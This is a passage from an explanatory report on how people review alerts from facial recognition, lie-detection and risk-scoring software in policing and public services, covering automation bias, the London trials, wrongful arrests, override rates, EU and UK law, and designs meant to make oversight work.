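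Sometimes people trust software too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They were less forgiving of the model's mistakes than of a person's.

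These participants could see the correct answers, so they could recognise the mistakes. A guard can likewise see when a weapons detector keeps flagging bags of crisps, and may start to ignore it. With thousands of false alerts for every few offenders, that is a real danger, because a guard who ignores the alerts will also dismiss the rare correct one.

It is less clear that reviewers would stop trusting a deception detector, because they seldom find out that an alert was wrong. If the flagged traveller seems nervous under questioning, reviewers may count the alert as a success.

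Aversion to software's advice and deference to it both reduce accuracy, and their combined effect shows in the largest summary of the field. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while combinations tended to gain in tasks that involved creating something.

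People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding people tended to make the results less accurate than the AI alone. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI's advice is bad.

Von Schenk's judges fit the pattern. They were right 46.5% of the time alone and 56.5% with the detector, which was right 66.9% of the time by itself. These averages treat a false accusation and a missed lie as equally bad, so they don't justify removing a reviewer who can identify honest people. But reviewers can barely identify honest people when they judge lies by demeanour.

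### What makes people follow or reject a flag

Several differences between the experiments help to explain why people accept one machine's advice and resist another's, including whether following the advice means accusing someone. Von Schenk's judges readily followed verdicts that let them believe someone but resisted verdicts that required an accusation. The students in the flight simulator did not have to accuse anyone when they followed the computer.

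People also resist advice more when they think they can do better, whether or not they are right. Flight students often didn't check their instruments when they could have, perhaps because they had learned to trust the aid. Most people think they can tell when someone is lying, and that confidence may have led Loconte's participants to overrule a detector that was much better at it than they were.

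People are more likely to defer to advice when they have asked for it, when it comes before they have formed their own view, and when it confirms what they already believe. The last two conditions will often hold for officers who use a suspicion detector. The first depends on whether the officers wanted the system or their managers imposed it.

It is uncertain how far officers would share this reluctance to accuse. Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public, who gained little by calling someone a liar. Stopping people is part of an officer's job, and to the officer a stop can feel like a routine check rather than an accusation. A guard who ignores an alert about a man who then stabs someone will also have to explain himself, but he may never be asked about the innocent people he searched.

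## Records of human review in policing and public services

Police records of face recognition usually count arrests but not the alerts that officers rejected. London's early trials are an exception, because outsiders watched officers deal with each alert. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) held ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray observed the last six from inside the control room for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

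When officers there accepted a match, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who looked for the person and asked for proof of identity. Most people produced a document, and officers could also scan fingerprints. These checks showed whether a match was correct, which most records of review do not include.

### What happened to 42 alerts

| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
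| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped someone who was not the person on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

Officers confirmed 19% of all alerts as correct, and 36% of those that led to a stop. Review therefore helped, but officers still stopped more wrong people than right ones. If every match they rejected was wrong, then excluding the four people they lost, officers started with 30 wrong matches and eight right ones, and removed 16 of the wrong ones. That would improve the odds that a match is correct by a factor of about 2.1, compared with 2.9 for Howard's volunteers when they saw a "same" label. The true factor may be lower, because nobody checked the identity of the people officers let pass.

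Officers accepted the first seven alerts in the analysis, six of which were wrong. They first rejected a match partway through the third trial, when the software matched a passer-by to a photograph of a much older woman. Briefings had told officers that an alert was never enough to establish identity, but one briefing also described the technology as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Fussey and Murray noticed less of this overconfidence in later trials, and officers rejected more matches. Watchlists, locations and equipment were changing at the same time, so officers' experience may not be the only reason for the change.

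In the last two trials, in Romford, officers on the street carried phones that received each alert at the same time as the control room. The phones also listed matches too weak to trigger an alert. The Met intended these officers to be a second check, but they never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, and they often acted on matches that it had rejected. In the final trial, the decision to stop someone was theirs at least five times, and they were wrong three times. One of their two correct stops was of a wanted person whom the control room had dismissed, so the second check did catch an error, but only by adding a stop.

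The share of wrong matches that lead to a stop depends on how the two checks are combined. If each of two reviewers independently accepts half of all wrong matches, a quarter of them lead to a stop when both reviewers must agree, and three quarters do when either one can order it.

Fussey and Murray also found a "presumption to intervene" in the control room, where officers began settling disagreements by trying to stop the person. In Soho, one officer was still considering an age difference between two pictures when a colleague left the van and stopped the man. The man was wanted, but officers confirmed none of that day's other eight alerts.

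A stricter setting might have prevented more wrong stops than the reviewers did. The software raised an alert when the similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.55. Fussey and Murray list the scores of 37 alerts from four trials in Soho and Romford. Only seven were above 0.60, and officers confirmed six of those as correct and rejected the other. A cut-off just above 0.60 would have prevented all nine wrong stops in those trials, but it would have missed two of the eight people the software correctly identified. This cut-off was chosen in hindsight from a handful of alerts, so it might not have done as well on another day.

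A correct identification did not always justify a stop. The software correctly recognised one person whose case the justice system had already dealt with, but who was still on an outdated watchlist. Comparing faces could not have revealed that the list was out of date. In another case, the software picked the wrong person, who happened to be wanted for something else, and officers arrested them. Measuring success by the number of arrests would count that false match as a success.

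Some people came under suspicion for avoiding the cameras. The first Romford trial ended early because so many officers were busy with people arrested after refusing to walk past the cameras. Fussey and Murray point out that such people may only be protecting their privacy. The journalist Tony Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Met chose not to respond to a draft of Fussey and Murray's report, but attacked the findings after publication.

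### False alerts in London today

The Metropolitan Police's false alert rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South East Londoner, which cites deployment records. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that the system falsely flagged ten people in that period and that officers arrested none of them. For the calendar year 2025, the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces.

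The force also quotes a false alert rate of 0.0003%, the share of all scanned faces that triggered a false alert. The share of alerts that are correct is more useful to an officer. If 0.56% of alerts are false, more than 99% identify the right person, compared with the 19% that officers confirmed in the early trials.

An alert counts as false whether an officer dismisses it or acts on it, so neither percentage measures how well officers review alerts, and the improvement must come from the software, its settings and the conditions of use. Of the ten people falsely flagged, four were not stopped, and officers spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. If officers recognised all four errors, they caught 40% of the false matches before approaching anyone. In the early trials they caught at most 16 of 30, or 53%. The numbers are too small to establish that review has got worse, but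 there is no sign in them that it has improved along with the software. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people tend to miss rare errors.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are few, but even if half the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts only about 5% of the time, and less often if the share were smaller. One possible explanation is bias in the software. Another is a watchlist with many Black people on it, which would give the software more opportunities to mistake a Black passer-by for someone listed.

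Results from London's streets may not hold elsewhere. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and received one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. A trial in Western Australia scanned more than 900,000 faces and produced 209 alerts. One alert is too few to estimate an error rate. A lower base rate of people on the watchlist at the stations could explain the contrast.

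Outsiders still know little about the reviewers themselves. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found in an audit that the Met did not refresh officers' training in live face recognition or keep an official record of who had completed it. The regulator still rated the force's data protection arrangements "reasonable" overall, as Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

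### The stop of Shaun Thompson

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who tries to prevent youth violence, walked past a police camera near London Bridge station on 23 February 2024. Facial recognition software matched him to his brother, who was on bail for allegedly assaulting Thompson. Ball (2026) recounts in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* that officers told Thompson he was a wanted man and, when he asked what for, said they were there to find out.

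The officers who stopped Thompson doubted that he was the man on the watchlist. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to the High Court's judgment in the case he later brought, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). Thompson says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today's judgment on the Met police's use of live facial recognition* that his bank cards and passport were not enough to convince them. Ball reports that photographs of the passport on his phone eventually convinced them. The stop lasted about 30 minutes.

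Brothers often look alike, so a person could easily have made the same mistake as the software. But automation bias alone does not explain what the officers did next, because they had doubts and Thompson offered them independent information. They seem to have treated the alert as an accusation that he had to disprove. A reviewer's doubts do not protect a suspect if the procedure, or the officer's sense of duty, still requires him to clear his name. The stop would also be missing from a count of arrests after false alerts, because the officers let him go.

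The Met paid Thompson a settlement over the stop. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, continued with a challenge to the policy the force adopted in September 2024. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras. On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the challenge. It found that the policy had adequate safeguards against abuse and did not allow arbitrary decisions, according to Eastern Eye's *London police win court battle over live facial recognition*. Thompson said he would appeal.

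Holgate and Farbey stressed that they were not judging the merits of the technology, and the claimants had raised no argument about whether its use was proportionate. The ruling therefore settles, subject to appeal, whether the policy was clear enough to count as law, but it is not evidence that officers catch false matches.

### Arrests after a database search

Mistakes also occur when police search a database after a crime. The best-known example is the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, documented in detail in his lawsuit. In 2018 a man stole several watches from a shop. The Michigan State Police used a poor-quality still from the shop's camera to search a database, and the software returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The resulting report included a warning that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

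A Detroit detective then showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams, and the police used her choice to get a warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still during questioning, he held it next to his face and said it was not him. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and in 2024 the city settled his lawsuit.

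Several people reviewed the match before the arrest, but the line-up added almost no independent information. The software had searched for a man who looked like the thief in the video, and the contractor then used the same video to pick the man who looked most like the thief. An innocent lookalike would probably pass both tests for the same reason. Checking where Williams was on the day of the theft could have produced evidence that did not depend on his face.

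Other departments have made the same mistake. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported, based on records from 23 police departments, that 15 had arrested people identified by software without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In the eight wrongful arrests then known, police had often skipped basic checks, such as verifying an alibi. The figures do not give a national rate, because the newspaper examined departments that kept detailed records, and some people arrested without independent evidence may have been guilty.

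Such arrests have continued. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites three cases reported over the previous year in which people spent months in jail after a wrong face match. One began with a bank fraud investigation in North Dakota, another involved police in Jacksonville, Florida, and the third involved police departments in Maryland. In Britain, software engineer Alvi Choudhury plans to sue Thames Valley Police after face recognition confused him with a burglar, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

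Some guidance to officers appears to discourage them from doubting a match or from using the software's results in a suspect's favour. Laperruque quotes a Chicago police training presentation that told officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." He also reports a claim by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, about an app that American immigration officers use to scan faces. Thompson said officials had told him that the agency treated an apparent match as definitive, and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing American citizenship. If so, the reviewer can disregard the best independent information available.

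Individual cases cannot show how often review fails. A wrongful arrest may lead to a lawsuit and newspaper reports, but a detective who discards a bad match may leave no record. Police statistics do not always show these successes either. The Metropolitan Police's *Retrospective facial recognition equality impact assessment* reports that the force carried out 7,745 searches for suspects in stored images in the first half of 2025 and passed 3,147 matches to investigators. The totals do not separate searches in which the software found nobody from those in which a reviewer rejected what it found.

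The number of wrongful arrests is also uncertain. Police have often kept their use of face recognition from courts and defendants, as Laperruque notes, so some people may never learn that software led the police to them.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Police held Taki Allen, a teenager, at gunpoint after software mistook his snack for a gun, even though human reviewers had caught the error. The school's principal wrote to families that the school system's safety staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support. Officers then handcuffed and searched Allen.

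The reviewers had therefore cancelled the alert before the police arrived, but the principal, who had received it, did not realise it had been cancelled. A test of how accurately the reviewers judged images would count this case as a success and miss the fault, which was that someone could act on an alert without knowing the result of the review. The vendor, Omnilert, said the process had worked as intended. That may be true of the step in which its software sends an image to a person, but a school needs the cancellation to reach everyone who has seen the alert.

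### Flags for unusual driving

The US Border Patrol collects records from cameras that read number plates and uses software to flag driving patterns that the software classifies as suspicious. Officers then pull over the flagged cars. Laperruque describes an officer who stopped a woman on a road trip through several states in September 2025 and told her that her driving pattern had been flagged. He also cites other stops based on driving patterns in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin, and a separate government programme that flags people for their financial activity.

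These flags resemble the behavioural signs that SPOT officers looked for, because an innocent person and a smuggler may both take an indirect route or turn back after a short visit. The driver can explain the journey, but the officer may be unable to confirm the explanation at the roadside.

Drivers often learned the real reason for these stops only by asking or through court proceedings. Laperruque calls this parallel construction, where officers give a different basis for a stop and leave out how they came to suspect the person. The practice hides the software's flag from judges. It also makes the hit rate impossible to calculate from ordinary stop records, because a stop prompted by software looks the same as one for a traffic offence.

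Even officers who act on such a system may know little about it. In an Oregon court case, an immigration officer testified that a raid was based on a lead from ELITE, a program that maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely they are to be at an address. He did not know what evidence its recommendations were based on. An officer in that position cannot check the score before deciding whether to follow it.

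### What override rates measure

Public bodies sometimes cite overrides as proof that staff really make the decisions, but critics say the rarity of overrides proves the opposite. From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation. It attributed this to clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors and belief that the process was objective.

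AlgorithmWatch also reported on RisCanvi, which prisons in the Spanish region of Catalonia use to assess risks such as violence and reoffending. Staff there disagreed with its result in about 3% of cases. Both rates are low, but a low rate can have very different causes. Let e be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and f the share of correct outputs that they reject. Then:

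override rate = (e × c) + [(1 − e) × f]

Reviewers who override 1% of a system's outputs may be catching every error or missing almost all of them. They catch every error if the software is wrong in 1% of cases and they reject exactly those cases. They miss 99% of errors if the software is wrong in 40% of cases and they reject a random 1% of its outputs. To tell which is happening, an investigator needs to know which outputs were wrong, or at least how the staff reached their decisions. The clerks' lack of time and fear of supervisors are therefore better evidence of deference in Poland than the override rate.

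In early trials of face recognition in London, officers rejected 38% of the alerts. If the 12 false alerts in 2025 made up 0.56% of the total, there were about 2,100 alerts that year. In the overlapping period to September 2025, the system falsely flagged four people whom officers did not stop. If officers rejected those alerts and few others, the override rate was around 0.2%, lower than in the trials by a factor of almost 200. Most of that fall would come from there being fewer errors to catch, because the share of errors that officers caught changed much less.

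A high override rate does not prove good judgement either. Since 2011 judges in Kentucky have had to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and the law made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that judges often overrode this default and gradually returned to their earlier habits. Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants, a pattern that resembles selective adherence.

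Judges may have good reasons for an override that the score does not reflect, such as something they learn at the hearing. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested whether judges' overrides improved bail decisions in an American city. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed an offence if released, so they compared judges who handled similar cases but released different shares of defendants.

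One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Their discretion gave defendants and the public little protection from the algorithm's mistakes. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it.

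## Legal duties of human review and tests of ways to improve it

Lawmakers who regulate suspicion software rely heavily on human reviewers to protect the people it flags. In November 2026 the British Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans for new rules on police face recognition. The announcement included an endorsement from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who mentioned "a real police officer making the final decision" among the safeguards. The European Union already has a detailed law that bans some uses of such software and requires human oversight of others.

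### What the EU's AI Act bans

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its bans took effect on 2 February 2025. One bars anyone from selling or using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the system relies solely on profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone) or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Police who used software like Harrisburg University's to pick out future criminals from photographs alone would probably break this rule.

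The word "solely" leaves room for systems that combine a profile with other information. The ban also exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, software may help detectives assess a suspect whose fingerprints were at the scene. It is less clear how the ban applies to a camera that flags a man as about to attack someone, because the vendor could argue that the software reacts to his current behaviour and does not profile him.

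Another ban covers software that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission interprets "safety" as the protection of life and health, so an employer may not use such software on cashiers to prevent theft. A university may use software that tracks where students look during an online exam, but not software that infers their anxiety. Under the guidelines, the ban does not stop a shop or bank from using cameras to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as it does not track its staff and has adequate safeguards.

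The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the limited reliability, poor specificity and limited generalisability of emotion recognition. These weaknesses correspond to three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for inferring emotion from a face. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and pupils. Yet the Act lets police and border agencies use emotion recognition and lie detectors if other law permits it. The weaknesses are no smaller at a border than in an office, and a traveller facing a border officer is hardly in a stronger position than a worker or pupil.

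### What the Act requires of reviewers

The Act classes these permitted uses as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

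| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | Banned since February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Lie detection by police or border agencies | High-risk |
| Emotion recognition elsewhere, such as among a shop's customers | High-risk |
| Detecting cheating in exams | High-risk |
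| Identifying people at a distance by their faces | High-risk, with a ban on most live police use in public places |

The Act requires high-risk lie detectors to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the vendor must declare, but it sets no minimum. Vendors of police and border lie detectors can generally certify their own compliance. They or their customers must register the systems, but in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Outsiders could therefore have the same difficulty getting information as Breyer had when he sought the iBorderCtrl documents.

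Article 14, on human oversight, requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that the reviewer can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The vendor must also enable the reviewer to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules give the reviewer the power to reject a flag, but the reviewer may still be unable to tell which flags are wrong.

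The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check for policing, migration, border control or asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule doesn't cover inferences about lying, emotion or intent, although these are harder to check than a match between photographs, which reviewers can compare. If the number of reviewers is meant to reflect the difficulty of the judgement, these inferences should need more reviewers than a face match, but lawmakers may have thought mistaken identity the more serious danger.

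### When a flag counts as a decision

EU data-protection law regulated automated decisions before the AI Act did. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A separate directive similarly allows police to take such decisions only under a law that provides safeguards, including the right to human intervention.

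An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice limited that option on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency, which calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A different ruling would have left a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not count as having decided anything.

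A suspicion flag could count as a decision for the same reason. If a shop's guards eject nearly everyone the software flags, the shop and the vendor will struggle to argue that the guards make the decision. This is less certain for police, because the Court was interpreting the general regulation and not the police directive, and a brief stop may not have a significant enough effect.

The SCHUFA test also has a weakness as a protection for innocent people, because it concerns how heavily reviewers rely on a score, not whether they notice when it is wrong. Guards could satisfy it by dismissing flags at random.

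Britain kept the EU rule after Brexit and then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The tightest restrictions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, and the regulator has updated its guidance on such data to reflect the Act, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Emotion recognition may fall outside some of those restrictions because British law defines biometric data as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, and a measurement of a facial expression doesn't identify anyone. The EU AI Act's definition has no such condition.

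### Britain's plans for inferential technology

That gap is one reason the scope of Britain's planned law on police biometrics matters. In its consultation of December 2025, the Home Office asked whether the law should cover inferential technology. Its main example was a camera that alerts police when someone repeatedly paces a known suicide spot, but it also mentioned software that helps police spot behaviour associated with crime. It proposed requiring police to show that any use of the technology is necessary and proportionate. A strict reading of "necessary" could exclude a detector that does not work, but only if somebody tests the detector.

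Campaigners and academics disagreed about what to do with such tools. Privacy International wanted the government to prohibit inferential technologies. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wanted the law to cover any tool that police use to infer information about people or to profile them. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) preferred proportionate, evidence-based regulation, with general rules in an act of Parliament and detailed ones in secondary legislation. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, warned against copying the EU. Its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* called the AI Act's safeguards vague at best and easy to get around at worst.

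The government replied on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The government intends to pass a law on biometrics, face recognition and "similar technologies" that will cover police and other public bodies. A new independent body will monitor compliance and enforce standards, and in serious cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. There will also be a statutory code of practice, but Big Brother Watch objected that such codes offer little legal accountability if police breach them.

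Two of the planned requirements could affect lie and emotion detectors. First, the government wants independent tests for bias by age, gender or race. Rhue's findings about Black and white faces are a good reason to have these tests, but a detector that was equally inaccurate for every group could pass them. The second requirement addresses that problem more directly. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the government says in its response that systems should be properly evaluated and based on sound science.

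A requirement of sound science, if applied strictly, could prevent most of these detectors from being used in public, so it matters who applies it. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of biometrics and public cameras, welcomed the plans. But he listed several questions they leave open, including who will decide whether each technology is effective and acceptable. He also wanted Parliament to be able to add other technologies to the law later.

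None of this is law yet. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative programme, confirmed that the rules would be in a Police Reform Bill. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reports that in July the Home Secretary told a House of Lords committee she was still working out the policy. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce the bill in Parliament. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into whether new police technologies deliver the benefits the government expects (*New inquiry*, 2026).

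### Green's objection to relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who also ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argued that laws like these can make matters worse. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. All depended on people being able to correct the software, but the evidence he reviewed suggests they generally cannot.

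If Green is right, requiring human oversight fails to help and also makes a flawed tool easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any complaint about accuracy by promising that a person will check the result. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who may have had little chance of noticing the error. Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

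The main reply is that most reviewers have worked under poor conditions and that better design could help them. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what that person should do. Correcting errors requires different information, time and training from explaining a decision or taking responsibility for it. They want the law to regulate the person and the machine as one system.

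Green, like his critics, would accept oversight that an agency had shown to work, but they disagree about how likely that is. London's early face recognition trials give some support to the more hopeful view. Officers rejected up to 16 of 30 wrong matches, and without them police might have approached all 30 people. But those officers could compare two faces, while someone reviewing a flag for lying or intent has no such comparison to make. Researchers have tested whether better design can make that kind of review work too.

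### Judging first and thinking harder

Hiding a flag until the reviewer has made a judgement is a simple way to reduce its influence. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In two experiments, participants judged whether defendants were guilty of various crimes, with help from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw its advice before judging and others afterwards. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

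This evidence is unusually relevant because the advice concerned guilt. But the participants had information about each case to assess, whereas an officer responding to a flag for nervousness has only the nervous person to assess. The measure reduces the machine's influence but does not remove it. Estévez-Almenzar's participants always gave their own answer first, yet bad advice still made them much less accurate on hard pairs of faces.

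Hiding a flag is also difficult when an officer sees only flagged people, because being asked to judge someone reveals the flag. A control room could solve this by mixing in people whom the software had not flagged. In the street example, adding one such person for every alert would double the number of people to assess from about 5,000 to 10,000. Officers would then make their first judgements without knowing whom the software had flagged, but this would not make them better at judging demeanour.

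Other designs try to make people think about the advice instead of accepting it as soon as it appears. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 people, who chose substitutes for high-carbohydrate ingredients in pictures of meals. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

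Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most. A police force that chose its software based on officers' preferences might therefore reject the version that best protected innocent people. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Nobody appears to have tested them on flags for lying or intent. Careful thought can help a cook work out which ingredient contains more carbohydrate, but thinking longer about a frightened face doesn't tell an officer why the person is frightened.

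Warning people about automation bias has produced mixed results. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that training about the bias made students less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems that the computer had not reported. *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) found that neither such training nor on-screen prompts to verify what the automation told them had any effect on professional airline crews. Article 14's requirement that reviewers remain aware of automation bias may therefore achieve little if vendors meet it with a warning in the manual.

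### Accountability

Reviewers might check more carefully if they had to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this on students. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The same approach had no significant effect on professional pilots, who may already feel accountable because their lives usually depend on their decisions.

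In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of earlier research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think more openly and critically. People should know before deciding that they will have to explain their reasoning, and they should not know what their audience wants to hear. If they do know, they tend to say what will please it.

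An officer usually knows that superiors will mind a missed attacker more than a needless search, so acting on the flag is the safest choice for the officer. Greater accountability could therefore increase wrong stops unless supervisors reviewed them as closely as they reviewed missed offenders. Supervisors would need a record of every flag, the reason for each decision and what the officer found. These experiments did not involve flags for guilt, so we don't know how such reviews would affect officers.

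### Planting known errors

Airports use a similar method to keep baggage screeners alert. Software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. For a face recognition reviewer, the equivalent would be an alert that managers know is wrong.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might fail. Their checking was still incomplete, and the sample was very small.

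Planting errors would also let a police force measure the share of wrong alerts that reviewers reject, which it cannot learn from its ordinary records. London had 12 false alerts among roughly 2,100 in 2025, too few to measure how well officers review them. Suppose the force planted another 200 wrong matches over the year, about four a week, and cancelled them before officers approached anyone. If officers rejected half of them, the estimate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points. Wrong matches would also rise from 0.56% to about 9% of all alerts, which might counter people's tendency to miss rare errors. Officers might also start rejecting more correct matches, so the force would have to measure how often they reject correct matches as well as wrong ones.

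Planting false alerts suits lie and emotion detectors less well, because when offenders are rare nearly all their alerts are already wrong, and adding more would hardly change what officers see. Officers lack feedback, which managers could provide by sending in volunteers, some with a harmless parcel to smuggle and some with nothing to hide, and telling officers afterwards who was who. This would at least show whether review works. But if people's behaviour reveals little about their intentions, feedback can't make officers much better at judging them.

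### A second reviewer

In *Unfamiliar face matching* (2015), Dowsett and Burton report four experiments in which pairs of people were consistently more accurate at comparing faces than individuals, mainly because the weaker member of each pair improved. This supports the AI Act's rule for identifications, although the participants did not see a machine's answer, which might have influenced them.

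A second person has helped less with automation. In tests by Skitka and colleagues, students in teams were as likely as students working alone to miss problems and follow wrong instructions. Automation bias also persisted among the professional crews. Two people who see the same advice can both be misled by it, and each may assume that the other is checking. The Act's requirement that the two reviewers verify an identification separately is therefore important. An officer who confirms a colleague's decision after hearing it has not verified the identification separately.

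Even two independent reviewers would add little if they judged people by demeanour. Suppose each correctly judges 54% of offenders and 54% of innocent people, and police stop someone only if both reviewers agree. Of the 8 offenders and 5,000 innocent people flagged in the street example, about 2 offenders and 1,060 innocent people would remain. That is roughly 450 innocent people for each offender, compared with just over 500 after one review, and the reviewers would have let almost three quarters of the offenders go. Real reviewers would probably achieve a smaller improvement, because they are likely to share mistaken beliefs, such as that liars look away.

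### Requiring independent information

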